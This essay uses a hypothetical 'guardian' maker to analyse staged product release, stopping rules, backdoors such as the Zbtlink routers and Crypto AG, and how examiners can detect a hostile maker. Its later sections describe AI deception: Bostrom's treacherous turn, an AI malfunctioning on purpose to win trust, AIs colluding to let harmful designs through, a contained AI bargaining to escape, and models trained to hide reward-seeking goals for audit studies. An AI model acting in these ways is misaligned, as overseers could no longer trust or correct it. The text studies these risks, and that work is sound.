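Ordinary pills are the easiest case because doctors can follow the people who take them, those who fall ill can stop, and the pills rarely harm anyone else. One exception was the drug DES, which caused cancer in some of its users' daughters.

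A sealed battery is harder to manage. Its owner will notice a fire but may never notice that the battery is being used to spy on them. A recall works only if owners hear about it and send their batteries back. A manufacturing flaw harms one household at a time, but a hidden function triggered by a signal could set fire to a million batteries on the same night.

Now suppose the guardian offers a vaccine made from a live virus that passes from person to person, so that vaccinating a few people protects many. The examiner chooses the number of volunteers, but the spread after that depends on how contagious the virus is. If each infected person infects 1.5 others within a week, 100 volunteers would lead to 100 million new infections per week after about 34 weeks, as long as most people were still susceptible. If each person infects only half a person on average, 10,000 volunteers would lead to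 about 10,000 further infections before the virus died out.

| Product | Would anyone notice the harm? | Could anyone stop it? | Would it stay where it began? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | Usually, if the illness is rare or comes soon | Usually, by ending the treatment | Usually |
| Sealed battery | A fire, yes; spying, perhaps not | Only by getting the batteries back | Yes for a flaw, no for a planted signal |
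| Self-spreading vaccine | Only by also watching people nobody vaccinated | Probably not | No |

Viruses also mutate, so one that spreads weakly at first may not stay that way. The oral polio vaccine contains weakened live virus that can pass from vaccinated children to those around them. This often helps by immunizing some children whom vaccinators never reach. But where many children are unvaccinated, the virus can circulate long enough to regain its power to paralyze. In April 2016 about 150 countries stopped using the type 2 strain of the vaccine, since wild type 2 polio had disappeared. Virus descended from that strain still kept circulating among children who now had no immunity to it, and it has paralyzed more than 3,000 of them. Overall, the oral vaccine has prevented far more paralysis than it has caused.

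### Growing from ten thousand users

Suppose the examiner releases a guardian's drug to 10,000 people, and the number of users then grows tenfold every year. A harm that takes three years to develop will appear among the first 10,000 just as use reaches ten million. If it affects one user in 1,000, and a single dose is enough to cause it, doctors will see ten cases when about 10,000 people are already bound to fall ill.

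In general, if use multiplies by g every year and the harm takes D years to appear, then for every case that doctors can see, about

gᴰ

people will fall ill in the end, even if the release stops that day. Here that is 10³ = 1,000. If use only doubled each year, it would be 2³ = 8.

A rarer harm can make as many people ill as a more common one, because doctors notice it only after more people have used the product. If they need three cases to recognize the problem and use keeps growing tenfold, about 3,000 people will fall ill whether the harm affects one user in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

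Withdrawing a product also takes time. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites a median of about a year between the first report pointing towards a drug's withdrawal and the withdrawal itself. In the example, one more year would raise the toll from 10,000 to 100,000 with tenfold growth, or from 80 to 160 with doubling.

But when use grows slowly, some people die whom the drug would have saved. Suppose 100 million people need the drug, it would prevent 100,000 deaths a year if they all took it, and its use rises once a year until everyone has it.

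| Schedule | Users when a three-year harm appears | People who fall ill, at 1 in 1,000 | Years until everyone has the drug | Deaths the drug would have prevented in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth each year | 10 million | 10,000 | 4 | 389,000 |
| Threefold growth | 270,000 | 270 | 9 | 802,000 |
| Doubling | 80,000 | 80 | 14 | 1.24 million |
| 10,000 users for three years, then everyone | 10,000 | 10 | 3 | 300,000 |

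Compared with tenfold growth, doubling would spare 9,920 people the illness but lead to about 850,000 more deaths. Those deaths would occur only if the drug turned out to be worth using, but doubling would be a far worse choice even if the illness were always fatal and the examiner gave the drug an even chance of being worth using. Doubling makes much more sense for a product like the guardian's battery.

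The last schedule in the table beats tenfold growth on both counts. In the first three years, tenfold growth reaches so few patients that it prevents only about 1,100 deaths. In the fourth year, ten million people use the product while 90 million wait. An examiner who mainly fears a delayed harm does better by holding use steady until the delay has passed and then expanding as fast as the factories allow.

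The examiner doesn't know how long a harm will take to appear. If it took five years, the last schedule would expose all 100 million people to it, and 100,000 would fall ill. With doubling, only 320,000 people would be using the product by then. The first group may also be too small. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing even once among 10,000 people. Holding at a million users for three years would reveal about ten cases and prevent a few more deaths, but if the harm turned out to be common, 1,000 people would fall ill instead of ten. A reasonable compromise is to grow quickly to the size at which a harm worth worrying about would show up, and wait there.

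### Rules that halt the release

The London clinic that tested the antibody TGN1412 gave it to six volunteers about ten minutes apart. The first felt ill only after about an hour, when all six had already received it. European regulators have since advised giving a risky new drug to one person first and waiting before treating the next.

A release plan should also specify, before anyone takes the product, how many cases of harm will halt the release. Once cases appear, people who have invested money or hope in the product will find reasons to dismiss each one, and a guardian could probably do so very convincingly. A rule that counts every case regardless of the explanation is harder to argue with.

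Suppose that ten of the first 10,000 users would normally develop a certain illness each year, and the rule is to pause at 18 cases. A harmless drug has about a 1.4 percent chance of causing a pause, while a drug that doubles the rate of the illness has about a 70 percent chance. But if the examiner watches 20 unrelated illnesses in this way, a harmless drug has a 25 percent chance of causing at least one pause. A sensible rule would therefore stop new patients from starting while doctors investigate, and require stronger evidence before a permanent withdrawal.

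RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in small children. Its history in the United States shows that pausing a product's use can work but can also have drawbacks. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 others developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases among vaccinated infants, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later estimated the risk at about one in 10,000.

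Rotavirus killed few American children, but worldwide it killed about one child in 300 before the age of five, almost all of them in poor countries. RotaShield would have saved far more of those children than it harmed. The makers of the next two vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants to rule out the same problem, and neither reached the American market before 2006. A stopping rule that suits one population can be wrong for another, so the examiner should set separate limits for populations that differ a lot in how much they benefit.

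### What turns up after approval

Doctors often discover new dangers in approved drugs. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017 the FDA had taken new safety action on 71 of them, or 32 percent. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals.

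According to the ecancer reporter Janet Fricker, the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years. By then, a product would have almost 16,000 times as many users as at the start if use grew tenfold each year, and about 18 times as many if it doubled each year.

A newer study found a higher rate of safety actions in a riskier group of drugs. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on surrogate endpoints, between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69 percent), after a median of 2.2 years. This percentage is not comparable with Downing's because Mooghali and colleagues counted new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label and Downing did not. Only six drugs received new boxed warnings, and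 two left the market for safety reasons.

Mooghali and colleagues also found that the FDA took action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses of drugs it already expected to have problems. The difference could also arise because closer study finds more problems, which would mean that some of the other drugs have dangers nobody has noticed.

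It is less clear how long an examiner has to keep looking. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* found that 14 of 37 drugs gained a boxed warning after approval, while for 31 of the 37 the number of boxed warnings stopped changing after five years. An older study of all kinds of drugs, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years. Cancer drugs go to very sick patients under close supervision, which may be why their dangers are found sooner. For a product that healthy people will use for decades, the older result is probably the better guide.

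These drugs came from companies that mostly wanted them to be safe, and the drugs usually had a known target. Unless the examiner already trusts the guardian, they have no good reason to assume that a guardian's drug would need less watching.

### The Zbtlink routers

Watching a product in use can also reveal a hidden function. Zbtlink routers are made by the Chinese company Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics. In August 2026, Jacob Baines of the security company VulnCheck reported in *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* that they contain a remote-control program that starts whenever the router does. According to The Hacker News, the program tries to contact a server in China as often as every 35 seconds. It runs any command it receives with full control of the router, without checking who sent it. Baines impersonated the server on an isolated network and took over his own router.

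The program had the name of a harmless part of the operating system, and a buyer who tested only the internet connection would have found nothing wrong. But its calls had to go out over the network, where anyone recording the router's outgoing traffic could see them. Baines published such a recording, along with a list of the router's running programs in which two entries lacked the brackets that genuine entries have.

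All 21 files of firmware (built-in software) on the company's download page contained the program. According to The Hacker News, the files span more than two years. Their version numbers, which look like dates, run from September 2020 to May 2025.

TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* reports that Zbtlink called the program an after-sales maintenance tool that generally stayed only on sample units. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the program's presence in every public download. The company took the files offline and promised corrected versions. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether the program was deliberate, a forgotten maintenance feature or the result of supply-chain tampering, and that there was no public evidence of its use against customers.

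Finding the function did not establish its purpose. The decision to stop using the routers didn't have to depend on what the company intended, because anyone who could intercept the calls could take control.

Baines then bought an $88 router from a small New York company that had rebranded Zhibotong's hardware. *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* describes two older hidden functions in the router's 2019 firmware. One can collect the owner's internet login and redirect the router's traffic. Its backup address was unregistered, so Baines registered it, and within days 392 devices had contacted it, 390 of them from China. He considers the support-tool explanation untenable, partly because he found no way for a customer to request or authorize access.

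The other function waits for a command from the internet and never initiates contact, so a record of ordinary outgoing traffic would not have exposed it. Baines found it by reading the firmware, then located 203 affected devices in 22 countries by sending a short query across the internet. A hidden function in a guardian's battery would give off even fewer signals, because it would not need to communicate until it acted.

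Withdrawing the routers was harder than finding the program. The company stopped selling them a day after the report, according to HotNews.ro's *Noi „portițe de acces” neautorizat descoperite la routere chinezești*, but Baines estimated that at least 100,000 were in use worldwide, and VulnCheck couldn't determine exactly where. Many carry other companies' names. Schenck (2026) points out in *Maybe the FCC was onto something* that an American ban on new foreign-made routers that spring did not stop the sale of existing models. Baines advised owners to replace the device, because anyone who distrusts the maker shouldn't rely on the rest of its software. An examiner who may need to recall a product should therefore insist, before the first sale, on a register of every unit and its owner.

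### Limiting what a product can reach

The examiner can also reduce the damage a hidden function could do by limiting the product's connections. A battery without a radio can't receive a coded wireless signal. A router needs a network, but its owner can put it behind another maker's firewall that allows only connections on a short list. Baines recommends that anyone who keeps a Zbtlink router at least strictly control its outgoing traffic. The owner doesn't need to know what the hidden function is, because the function is useless if its messages are blocked.

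Limiting a product's working life also reduces how many units are in use at once. If a guardian sells a million batteries a month and each lasts five years, 60 million are in use at any time. If each lasts one year, only 12 million are in use, and all of them are gone a year after sales stop, even if no owner responds to a recall. If nobody may charge a battery more than 300 times, a trigger set for the 500th charge would never fire, and testing is easier because the examiner can put specimens through their entire permitted life in about 55 hours, at 11 minutes for each charge and discharge.

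The limit has to come from something the guardian didn't make, such as a charger that counts charges. The limit also requires making five times as many batteries, and it doesn't protect against a function tied to a calendar date. An examiner who fears that every unit might fail on the same day can cap the product's share of each important use, so that hospitals, for example, keep most of their equipment on ordinary batteries.

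Engineers can also have a small trusted component monitor a complicated untrusted one. Palumbo and Salvador (2025), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, placed a checker between a processor and its memory. When a user installs a program, the checker calculates a short code from each instruction and its address, and stores the codes. When the processor later fetches an instruction, the checker recalculates the code. If the new code differs from the stored one, the processor is running something the user didn't install, and the checker raises an alarm.

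The researchers imitated Trojans by making 10,000 random changes to what the processor fetched in each test. Checkers that used a single type of code missed up to about 3.5 percent of the changes. A checker that combined two types missed none, raised no false alarms, and added less than 1 percent to the processor's logic circuits.

A hostile maker wouldn't choose its changes at random. The combined codes have 22 bits for each 32-bit instruction, so on average at least 1,000 instructions share the same code at any given address, and a maker who knew the method could search them for a harmful one. The checker also can't detect a processor that fetches the right instructions but carries them out wrongly. Palumbo and Salvador assume that the supplier of the processor's circuit design is dishonest but that the design team and the foundry are honest. A guardian that made the whole chip would also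 make the checker, so the examiner would need to put someone else's checker outside the chip.

For many products the trusted part can be very simple. A temperature sensor that disconnects a battery when it gets hot would prevent some fires even if nobody knew how they start. It wouldn't help if the battery released all its energy in a fraction of a second.

### When to refuse

For some products none of these measures is enough, and the examiner has to consider refusing the product. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) consider this choice for a message from unknown extraterrestrials. People could print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper. A long technical message would need a computer, and if it were compressed, the instructions for unpacking it would be code, which might be dangerous to run.

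Hippke and Learned then imagine that the message contains an AI, which a cautious government runs on a computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The researchers have to talk to the AI to learn anything from it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or promise to save a guard's dying daughter. News leaks out, and part of the public wants the AI set free. Because the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, Hippke and Learned conclude that it will eventually get out. Nobody can certify such a message as harmless, so people must either destroy it or accept the risk.

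Hippke and Learned don't adequately support the step from some chance of escape to eventual escape. If the chance is one in a million each year, the chance of escape within a century is about one in 10,000, and the researchers could end the experiment long before that. Lack of certainty by itself can't be a reason to refuse to read a message, because nobody can certify aspirin as harmless either. Hippke and Learned agree. They judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message.

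The guardian's battery is easier to accept than the message because it can't bargain with its examiners, nobody can copy it at the press of a key, and a laboratory can test one while the rest stay in the warehouse. But the guardian can bargain, and the pressure on the Moon would be much like that on an examiner withholding a cure. This is another reason to fix the stopping rules before the patients know what they might lose.

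The comparison works best for products that spread. Hippke and Learned ask whether people should build tiny robots that cure cancer, and release them into the world, without understanding how they work. As with the self-spreading vaccine, a trial of these robots could become the full release.

Suppose such a vaccine would save a million lives a year for ten years, but might instead kill 1 percent of the world's population, or 80 million people. Counting only expected deaths, the examiner should accept it if the chance of disaster is below 12.5 percent. But if an injected version that doesn't spread would save 800,000 lives a year, the spreading version saves only two million more over the decade, and the acceptable chance falls to 2.5 percent. If the disaster would kill everyone, the acceptable chance falls to one in 4,000. No laboratory test could make an examiner confident that the risk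 is that low when the maker might be lying, so the examiner should refuse the spreading version and ask for the injected one.

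## What safe products show about the maker's intentions

Whether to accept the self-spreading vaccine depended on how likely the guardian was to be lying, and no test of the vaccine could measure that. But by the time a guardian offers such a vaccine, people may have used the guardian's batteries and drugs for years without trouble, and many will take that as a reason to trust it.

Trust can mean several things. A locksmith may be competent, reliable and honest about his prices but still keep a copy of a customer's key. He lacks goodwill, which here means wanting his customers to come to no harm.

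Product tests directly measure competence and reliability, and they expose some lies. If a guardian's labels have been accurate for a hundred products, the next label is probably accurate too. But any laboratory can check a label with a meter, so even a dishonest maker has good reason to label its products accurately. Accurate labels are therefore weak evidence for claims that nobody can check, such as a claim that a battery has no hidden functions. Passing a test is evidence of goodwill only if a maker without goodwill would probably have made a product that failed.

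Excellent products can even be a reason to worry, because a maker skilled enough to produce them may also be skilled enough to hide a danger in them. A guardian that can store twice the energy in half the weight could probably hide an igniter from a good laboratory, while a company that makes mediocre batteries probably couldn't.

### The argument from patience

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which driverless cars and robots have fewer accidents over the decades as their software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the world. It behaves better and better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous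 turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak because misbehaving would get it shut down, then strikes once it is strong enough to win.

Applied to a guardian whose products are under examination, the argument runs like this:

1. The maker may have aims that would harm its users, and may be able to pursue them better later, when it has more power or people depend on it more.
2. It knows that examiners judge it by its products, and that a harmful one would cost it this chance.
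3. It can afford to wait.
4. While it waits, it can make products as safe as a friendly maker's and keep its aims hidden.
5. So a hostile maker passes every product test that a friendly one passes.
6. A result that is equally likely from a hostile maker and a friendly one is no evidence about which of them made the product.

The last step is ordinary probability theory, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first four steps. The conclusion doesn't imply that the guardian is hostile. Someone who thought hostility 10 percent likely before the first battery arrived should still think it 10 percent likely after the hundredth product.

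The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this reasoning to that of sceptical theists, who say that terrible suffering is no evidence against God because people can't expect to understand God's reasons. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he points out that people rely on inference from experience all the time, and that giving it up causes practical as well as intellectual problems.

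The argument from patience discounts much less evidence, however, because it applies only to makers that know someone is judging them and would gain by passing. It doesn't weaken the evidence from a bridge that has stood for 50 years, since a bridge can't behave well in order to pass a test. Employers already allow for something similar when they put a new employee on probation, since most people behave well for three months if a job depends on it.

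Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that begins without any hostile plan. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it gives useful answers and earns the sponsor money, because it knows no better way to please him. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the pleasure centers of his brain would work more reliably. An examiner who could have read its mind during those years would have found no hostile plan. A guardian whose goal was to abolish disease might likewise supply excellent drugs until it had the power to abolish disease in a harmful way.

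### A hundred safe products

Real makers make mistakes, and the argument is much weaker against one that sometimes slips. Let h be the examiner's prior probability that the maker is hostile, and s the chance that any one of a hostile maker's products gives it away. If a friendly maker never produces anything suspicious, the probability that the maker is hostile after N clean products is

h(1 − s)ᴺ / (h(1 − s)ᴺ + 1 − h).

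Suppose the prior probability that a maker is hostile is 10 percent, and its first 100 products are all safe. If a hostile maker has a 1 in 100 chance of making each product unsafe, it will make 100 safe products in a row about 36.6 percent of the time, so the probability of hostility falls to 0.0366 / 0.9366, or about 4 percent. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it will do so 99 percent of the time, and the probability falls only to 9.9 percent.

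| How often a hostile maker slips | After 100 safe products | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 products | 3.9 percent | about 1 in 200,000 | practically zero |
| Once in 1,000 | 9.1 percent | 3.9 percent | about 1 in 200,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 9.9 percent | 9.1 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Never | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

A clean record is therefore useful only if it is about as long as the hostile maker's average run between slips. A hundred different inventions would be a long record for any company, but it would barely help an examiner rule out a hostile maker that slips once in 10,000. Selling a million copies of the same battery doesn't help much either, since they all share one design.

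The examiner doesn't know the slip rate. Suppose hostile makers are equally likely to be clumsy, slipping once in 100 products on average, or perfectly patient, never slipping. After 100 safe products, the probability of hostility is about 7 percent. It never falls below about 5.3 percent, however many safe products follow, because a safe record can rule out the clumsy maker but not the patient one. As the record grows, a hostile maker is also increasingly likely to be the patient kind, which is presumably more dangerous.

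One product that looks like sabotage can change the estimate of a maker's intentions far more than a hundred safe ones. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 products from friendly makers looks like sabotage by accident, compared with 1 in 100 from hostile makers. If the guardian's first product looks like sabotage, the odds of hostility rise tenfold, which moves the probability from 1 in 10 to slightly better than even. The examiner may never learn whether it was sabotage, as happened with the Zbtlink routers, whose maker described the remote-control program as a maintenance tool.

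### Impatience, slips and rivals

The weakest premise as stated is perfect concealment, since no maker that people have dealt with has kept it up forever. But the table shows that a maker's record can be nearly worthless as evidence even when its concealment is imperfect. The dispute is about whether a guardian would slip closer to once in 100 times or once in 10,000. Examiners can raise that rate, for example by making the maker disclose some of its designs, chosen at random.

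Whether a hostile maker waits to strike depends on its circumstances, which examiners can influence. Suppose a maker would have a 20 percent chance of success if it struck today and a 30 percent chance if it struck in a year. If there is a 25 percent chance that it will be replaced within the year, waiting succeeds 22.5 percent of the time, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 40 percent, waiting succeeds only 18 percent of the time, so it strikes now. An examiner who changes suppliers often would therefore have less reason to fear a long deception. The drawback is that some makers that would have waited and been replaced before striking would strike early instead, so changing suppliers often helps in those cases only if an early attack does less damage.

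Bostrom argues that an AI might not care about being shut down if it expects its makers to build another with the same goals. He suggests that it might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that reassures the engineers who study the failure and leads them to trust its successor.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that AIs would lie in wait by hiding their abilities. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which weeds out any system that hides what it can do. That seems right, but a guardian that supplies miraculous batteries isn't hiding its abilities. The same training would leave a hostile guardian in place as long as its products kept impressing people.

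Competition makes it harder for a maker to wait for an opportunity, because a rival might seize it first. A rival with equal knowledge could also recognize a hidden function and would profit from exposing it. *AGI Ruin* warns that very capable AIs might instead make a deal, in which an AI that checks another's design lets a harmful one through in return for a share of the designer's gains. Each AI would have to be confident that the other would keep the bargain. Yudkowsky expects that AIs able to reason about each other's code could have that confidence, though he excludes AIs of roughly human intelligence. Competition is therefore a sensible protection against companies and present-day AI systems, but a much less certain one against several very capable AIs.

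### Crypto AG

For almost half a century, Crypto AG, a Swiss firm founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, sold governments machines that worked but exposed their secrets. The machines scrambled diplomatic and military messages that only the intended recipient was supposed to be able to read. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, jointly owned the company from June 12, 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from June 30, 1994.

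The University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* describes how intermediaries hid the new owners even from the company's employees. It lists more than 60 customer countries, including Argentina, India, Iran and Libya, while DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* gives a figure of more than 120. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Miller (2020) made the details public in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, a *Washington Post* article whose title comes from the CIA's classified history.

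A customer could easily test what the machines were supposed to do. One machine turned a message into nonsense, and a second machine with the same settings turned the nonsense back into the message. The customer's own codebreakers could try to decode the nonsense and fail.

A cipher could pass such tests and still be weak. Suppose a machine offers 2¹²⁸ possible settings but secretly reduces them to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, before scrambling the message. An agency that knows about the reduction can try them all in about 18 minutes at a billion a second. Anyone else may find nothing wrong with the output, however much of it they study.

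The company also sold secure versions to some friendly governments, so a recommendation from one government, even one with excellent cryptographers, was no evidence that another government's machines were secure.

The secret leaked mostly through people and the use of the stolen messages. Some of Crypto's engineers noticed weaknesses in the ciphers. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, designed a stronger cipher, and about 50 machines containing it left the factory before managers stopped production. In 1986 President Reagan blamed Libya for bombing a Berlin nightclub and described Libyan messages in such detail that Iran, another Crypto customer, became suspicious.

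In 1992, Iran arrested the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler and held him for nine months on espionage charges, according to Coffee or Die's *Operation Rubicon*. He later claimed publicly that the machines were rigged, and the company fired him. The BND sold its share soon afterwards. Schneier (2020) points out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people knew about the machines' backdoors long before the documents came out. The CIA still kept the company until 2018, and Iran continued buying from it after releasing Bühler.

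The agencies slipped several times, and anyone who had taken the slips into account would have stopped buying. Customers who looked only at how well the machines worked would have had no reason to stop. A guardian would probably leave fewer clues, because it would have no salesmen to arrest and no engineers to puzzle over its designs, and it would not need to use its hidden functions before it struck.

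### Whether checking is easier than inventing

The argument from patience matters more if careful checking can't find everything harmful in a product. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says it can't, because a powerful AI's plans would rely on knowledge that people lack, so people couldn't work out all the consequences. He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, since they wouldn't know the physics it relies on.

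Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify such work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The AI researcher Jason Wei similarly notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but almost anyone can quickly check that the site works.

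Yudkowsky and Wei both seem right about the cases they have in mind. Yudkowsky's medieval visitor could feel that the air was cold, but could not have guessed that the refrigerant would damage the ozone layer. A visitor to Wei's website can see whether the photographs load, but not whether the site is copying private messages to a stranger.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to settle part of the dispute by testing a real air conditioner. He had complained that the top-rated portable model on Amazon had a serious fault that its buyers didn't notice. *Preregistration* (Wentworth, 2022) explains that the model's single hose blows hot air from the room out of the window, so warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and don't blame it for the warm air. A second hose, bringing in outdoor air to carry away the heat, would fix the problem.

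Christiano thought the second hose would improve efficiency by only 25 to 30 percent, citing official efficiency ratings and a comparison by the review site Wirecutter. Wentworth found that Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. He also found that the ratings gave 80 percent of their weight to conditions only 3 degrees Fahrenheit warmer outdoors than indoors, where leaking air hardly mattered.

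He then planned to test his own one-hose machine with and without a second hose made of cardboard, and published his prediction beforehand. He was about 90 percent confident that the second hose would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least half, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano predicted an increase of 33 to 43 percent.

*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (Wentworth, 2022) reports that both were wrong. The difference rose from 18.7 to 22.2 degrees, or 19 percent, with the fan on high, and by only 10 percent with the fan on low. But the room was also 13.1 degrees cooler than outdoors with the machine off, probably because of the cooler rooms next door, so most of the difference Wentworth had measured had nothing to do with the machine. Relative to the room's temperature with the machine off, one hose cooled it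 by 2.6 degrees and two hoses by 5.1, about the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he hadn't planned it in advance.

One reader pointed out that the one-hose air conditioner had cooled the room to about 66 degrees on a hot day, which is all most buyers want, and that people who want more can buy a two-hose model. On this view, the buyers hadn't missed anything important.

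The episode gives some support to each side. A careful person with a dozen thermometers, testing a household appliance whose physics is well understood, measured the wrong thing on his first attempt, and the official ratings and professional reviewers had not done much better. That should worry anyone who expects to check a guardian's inventions. But once Wentworth had said what the fault was, he could test for it in a day with some cardboard, without needing to know how to design an air conditioner.

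A specific accusation is much easier to check than a claim that nothing is wrong, as with the reports of AI examiners. Examiners can't easily check some claims without the maker's help. For example, if someone multiplies two secret 300-digit prime numbers and announces that the result has exactly two prime factors, nobody else can practically confirm it. But the examiner can refuse the number unless it comes with the factors, which a computer can check quickly, as with programs that carry their own proofs.

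*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that most of the things in the author's house are worse than they need to be because buyers don't know what to look for, and that people who delegated work to AI would have the same problem. One commenter replied that he could easily tell whether a chair was comfortable without being able to build one. Wentworth answered that some important properties are easy to check, but that a single property people need to survive and cannot check would be enough to cause disaster. The guardian's goodwill is one such property.

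### Withheld products and harmful combinations

Even if examiners could perfectly check every product the guardian released, they would learn nothing from the tests about the products it kept to itself.

In the 1920s the leading makers of light bulbs formed the Phoebus cartel and agreed that household bulbs should last 1,000 hours, although many had lasted 1,500 or more. The cartel tested its members' bulbs and fined those whose bulbs lasted too long. Each bulb lit the room safely and matched its label. A buyer could tell something was wrong only by knowing that bulbs could last longer. A British government inquiry in 1951 judged the limit partly reasonable, since bulbs built to last longer give less light for the same electricity.

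A guardian could do much more harm by withholding products. If it spent five years withholding a vaccine that would save a million lives a year, five million people would die, even though every product it had released was harmless. It might release a drug that cures half of patients when it could have released one that cures nearly all. Its choice of products could also shift power between people, for instance if it supplied governments with excellent cameras but never supplied citizens with a way to keep their messages private.

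Hostile withholding is especially hard to detect in a guardian because it is supposed to withhold things. An honest guardian would keep back a vaccine if making it would teach people how to build a deadly virus, and a hostile one would give the same reason. Outsiders would find out only by inventing the missing product themselves. If independent scientists repeatedly made useful discoveries that the guardian had called too dangerous, and no danger appeared, that would be evidence against it. This is another reason to keep human research going in fields where the guardian has a lead.

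Products that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as some pairs of drugs are, and there are too many combinations to test. With 100 guardian products on the market, a laboratory that spent a week on each of the 4,950 pairs would take about 95 years.

A hostile maker could also divide a hidden function among its products. The battery might contain a sensor that it needs to avoid overheating, while the solar panel contains a radio that reports faults. Each product would pass inspection because its part has a legitimate use. Only a household that owned both would have a system that recorded what people were doing and transmitted it. An examiner could make this harder by forbidding the guardian's products to exchange signals, though they might still communicate through the house wiring.

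Together, the guardian's products could give it enormous power even if none had a hidden function and all passed their tests. If hospitals, farms and power stations came to depend on them, the guardian could threaten to cut off the supply. The examiner could detect this only by tracking how much people depended on a single maker.

### Examining the maker itself

Crypto AG's customers could have learned more from the company's ownership records than from its machines. When the maker is an AI, examiners may also be able to study its goals, because engineers can copy it, question the copies thousands of times, and read the numbers that determine its behavior.

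Such experiments also answer a complaint about arguments like Bostrom's. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that a theory is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs. But the argument from patience suggests that earlier AIs should become better at noticing tests as they become more capable, and that some should behave differently when they notice. Christiano also expects researchers to be able to study this kind of deception before it becomes dangerous.

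In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, gave a language model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Developers often train models with a reward model, a second program that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents describing 52 quirks of these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained their model on the documents, then trained it to act on most of the quirks. It learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, and also acted on quirks that had appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal this goal when asked.

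Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

The successful teams used several methods, including a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to label. Researchers can then look for features connected with, say, pleasing a reward model. The model also revealed its goal when a researcher got it to write the user's side of the conversation, because it had learned to conceal the goal only in its own replies.

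If an audit like this caught a hostile maker 80 percent of the time and never flagged a friendly one, passing it would reduce a 10 percent probability of hostility to about 2 percent. 100 safe products would reduce it less, even if a hostile maker slipped once in 100. But the 80 percent figure is a guess from three successes. The three successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so the contest doesn't show how much each helped, and only one team worked without them. The hidden goal also affected the model's ordinary answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and a patient maker would avoid such visible signs.

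*AuditBench*, a 2026 follow-up by Abhay Sheshadri, Marks and others, extended this work to 56 models. The researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent then audited the models using different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones in which other models wrote a wide variety of questions for it to ask. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent much.

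These results make the earlier contest seem less decisive about the value of examining a model's internals. The difference may come from the auditors, since human experts might have used the same tools better. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples, and more thorough training against confessing made models harder to catch. Someone examining a real AI wouldn't know how it had acquired its goals.

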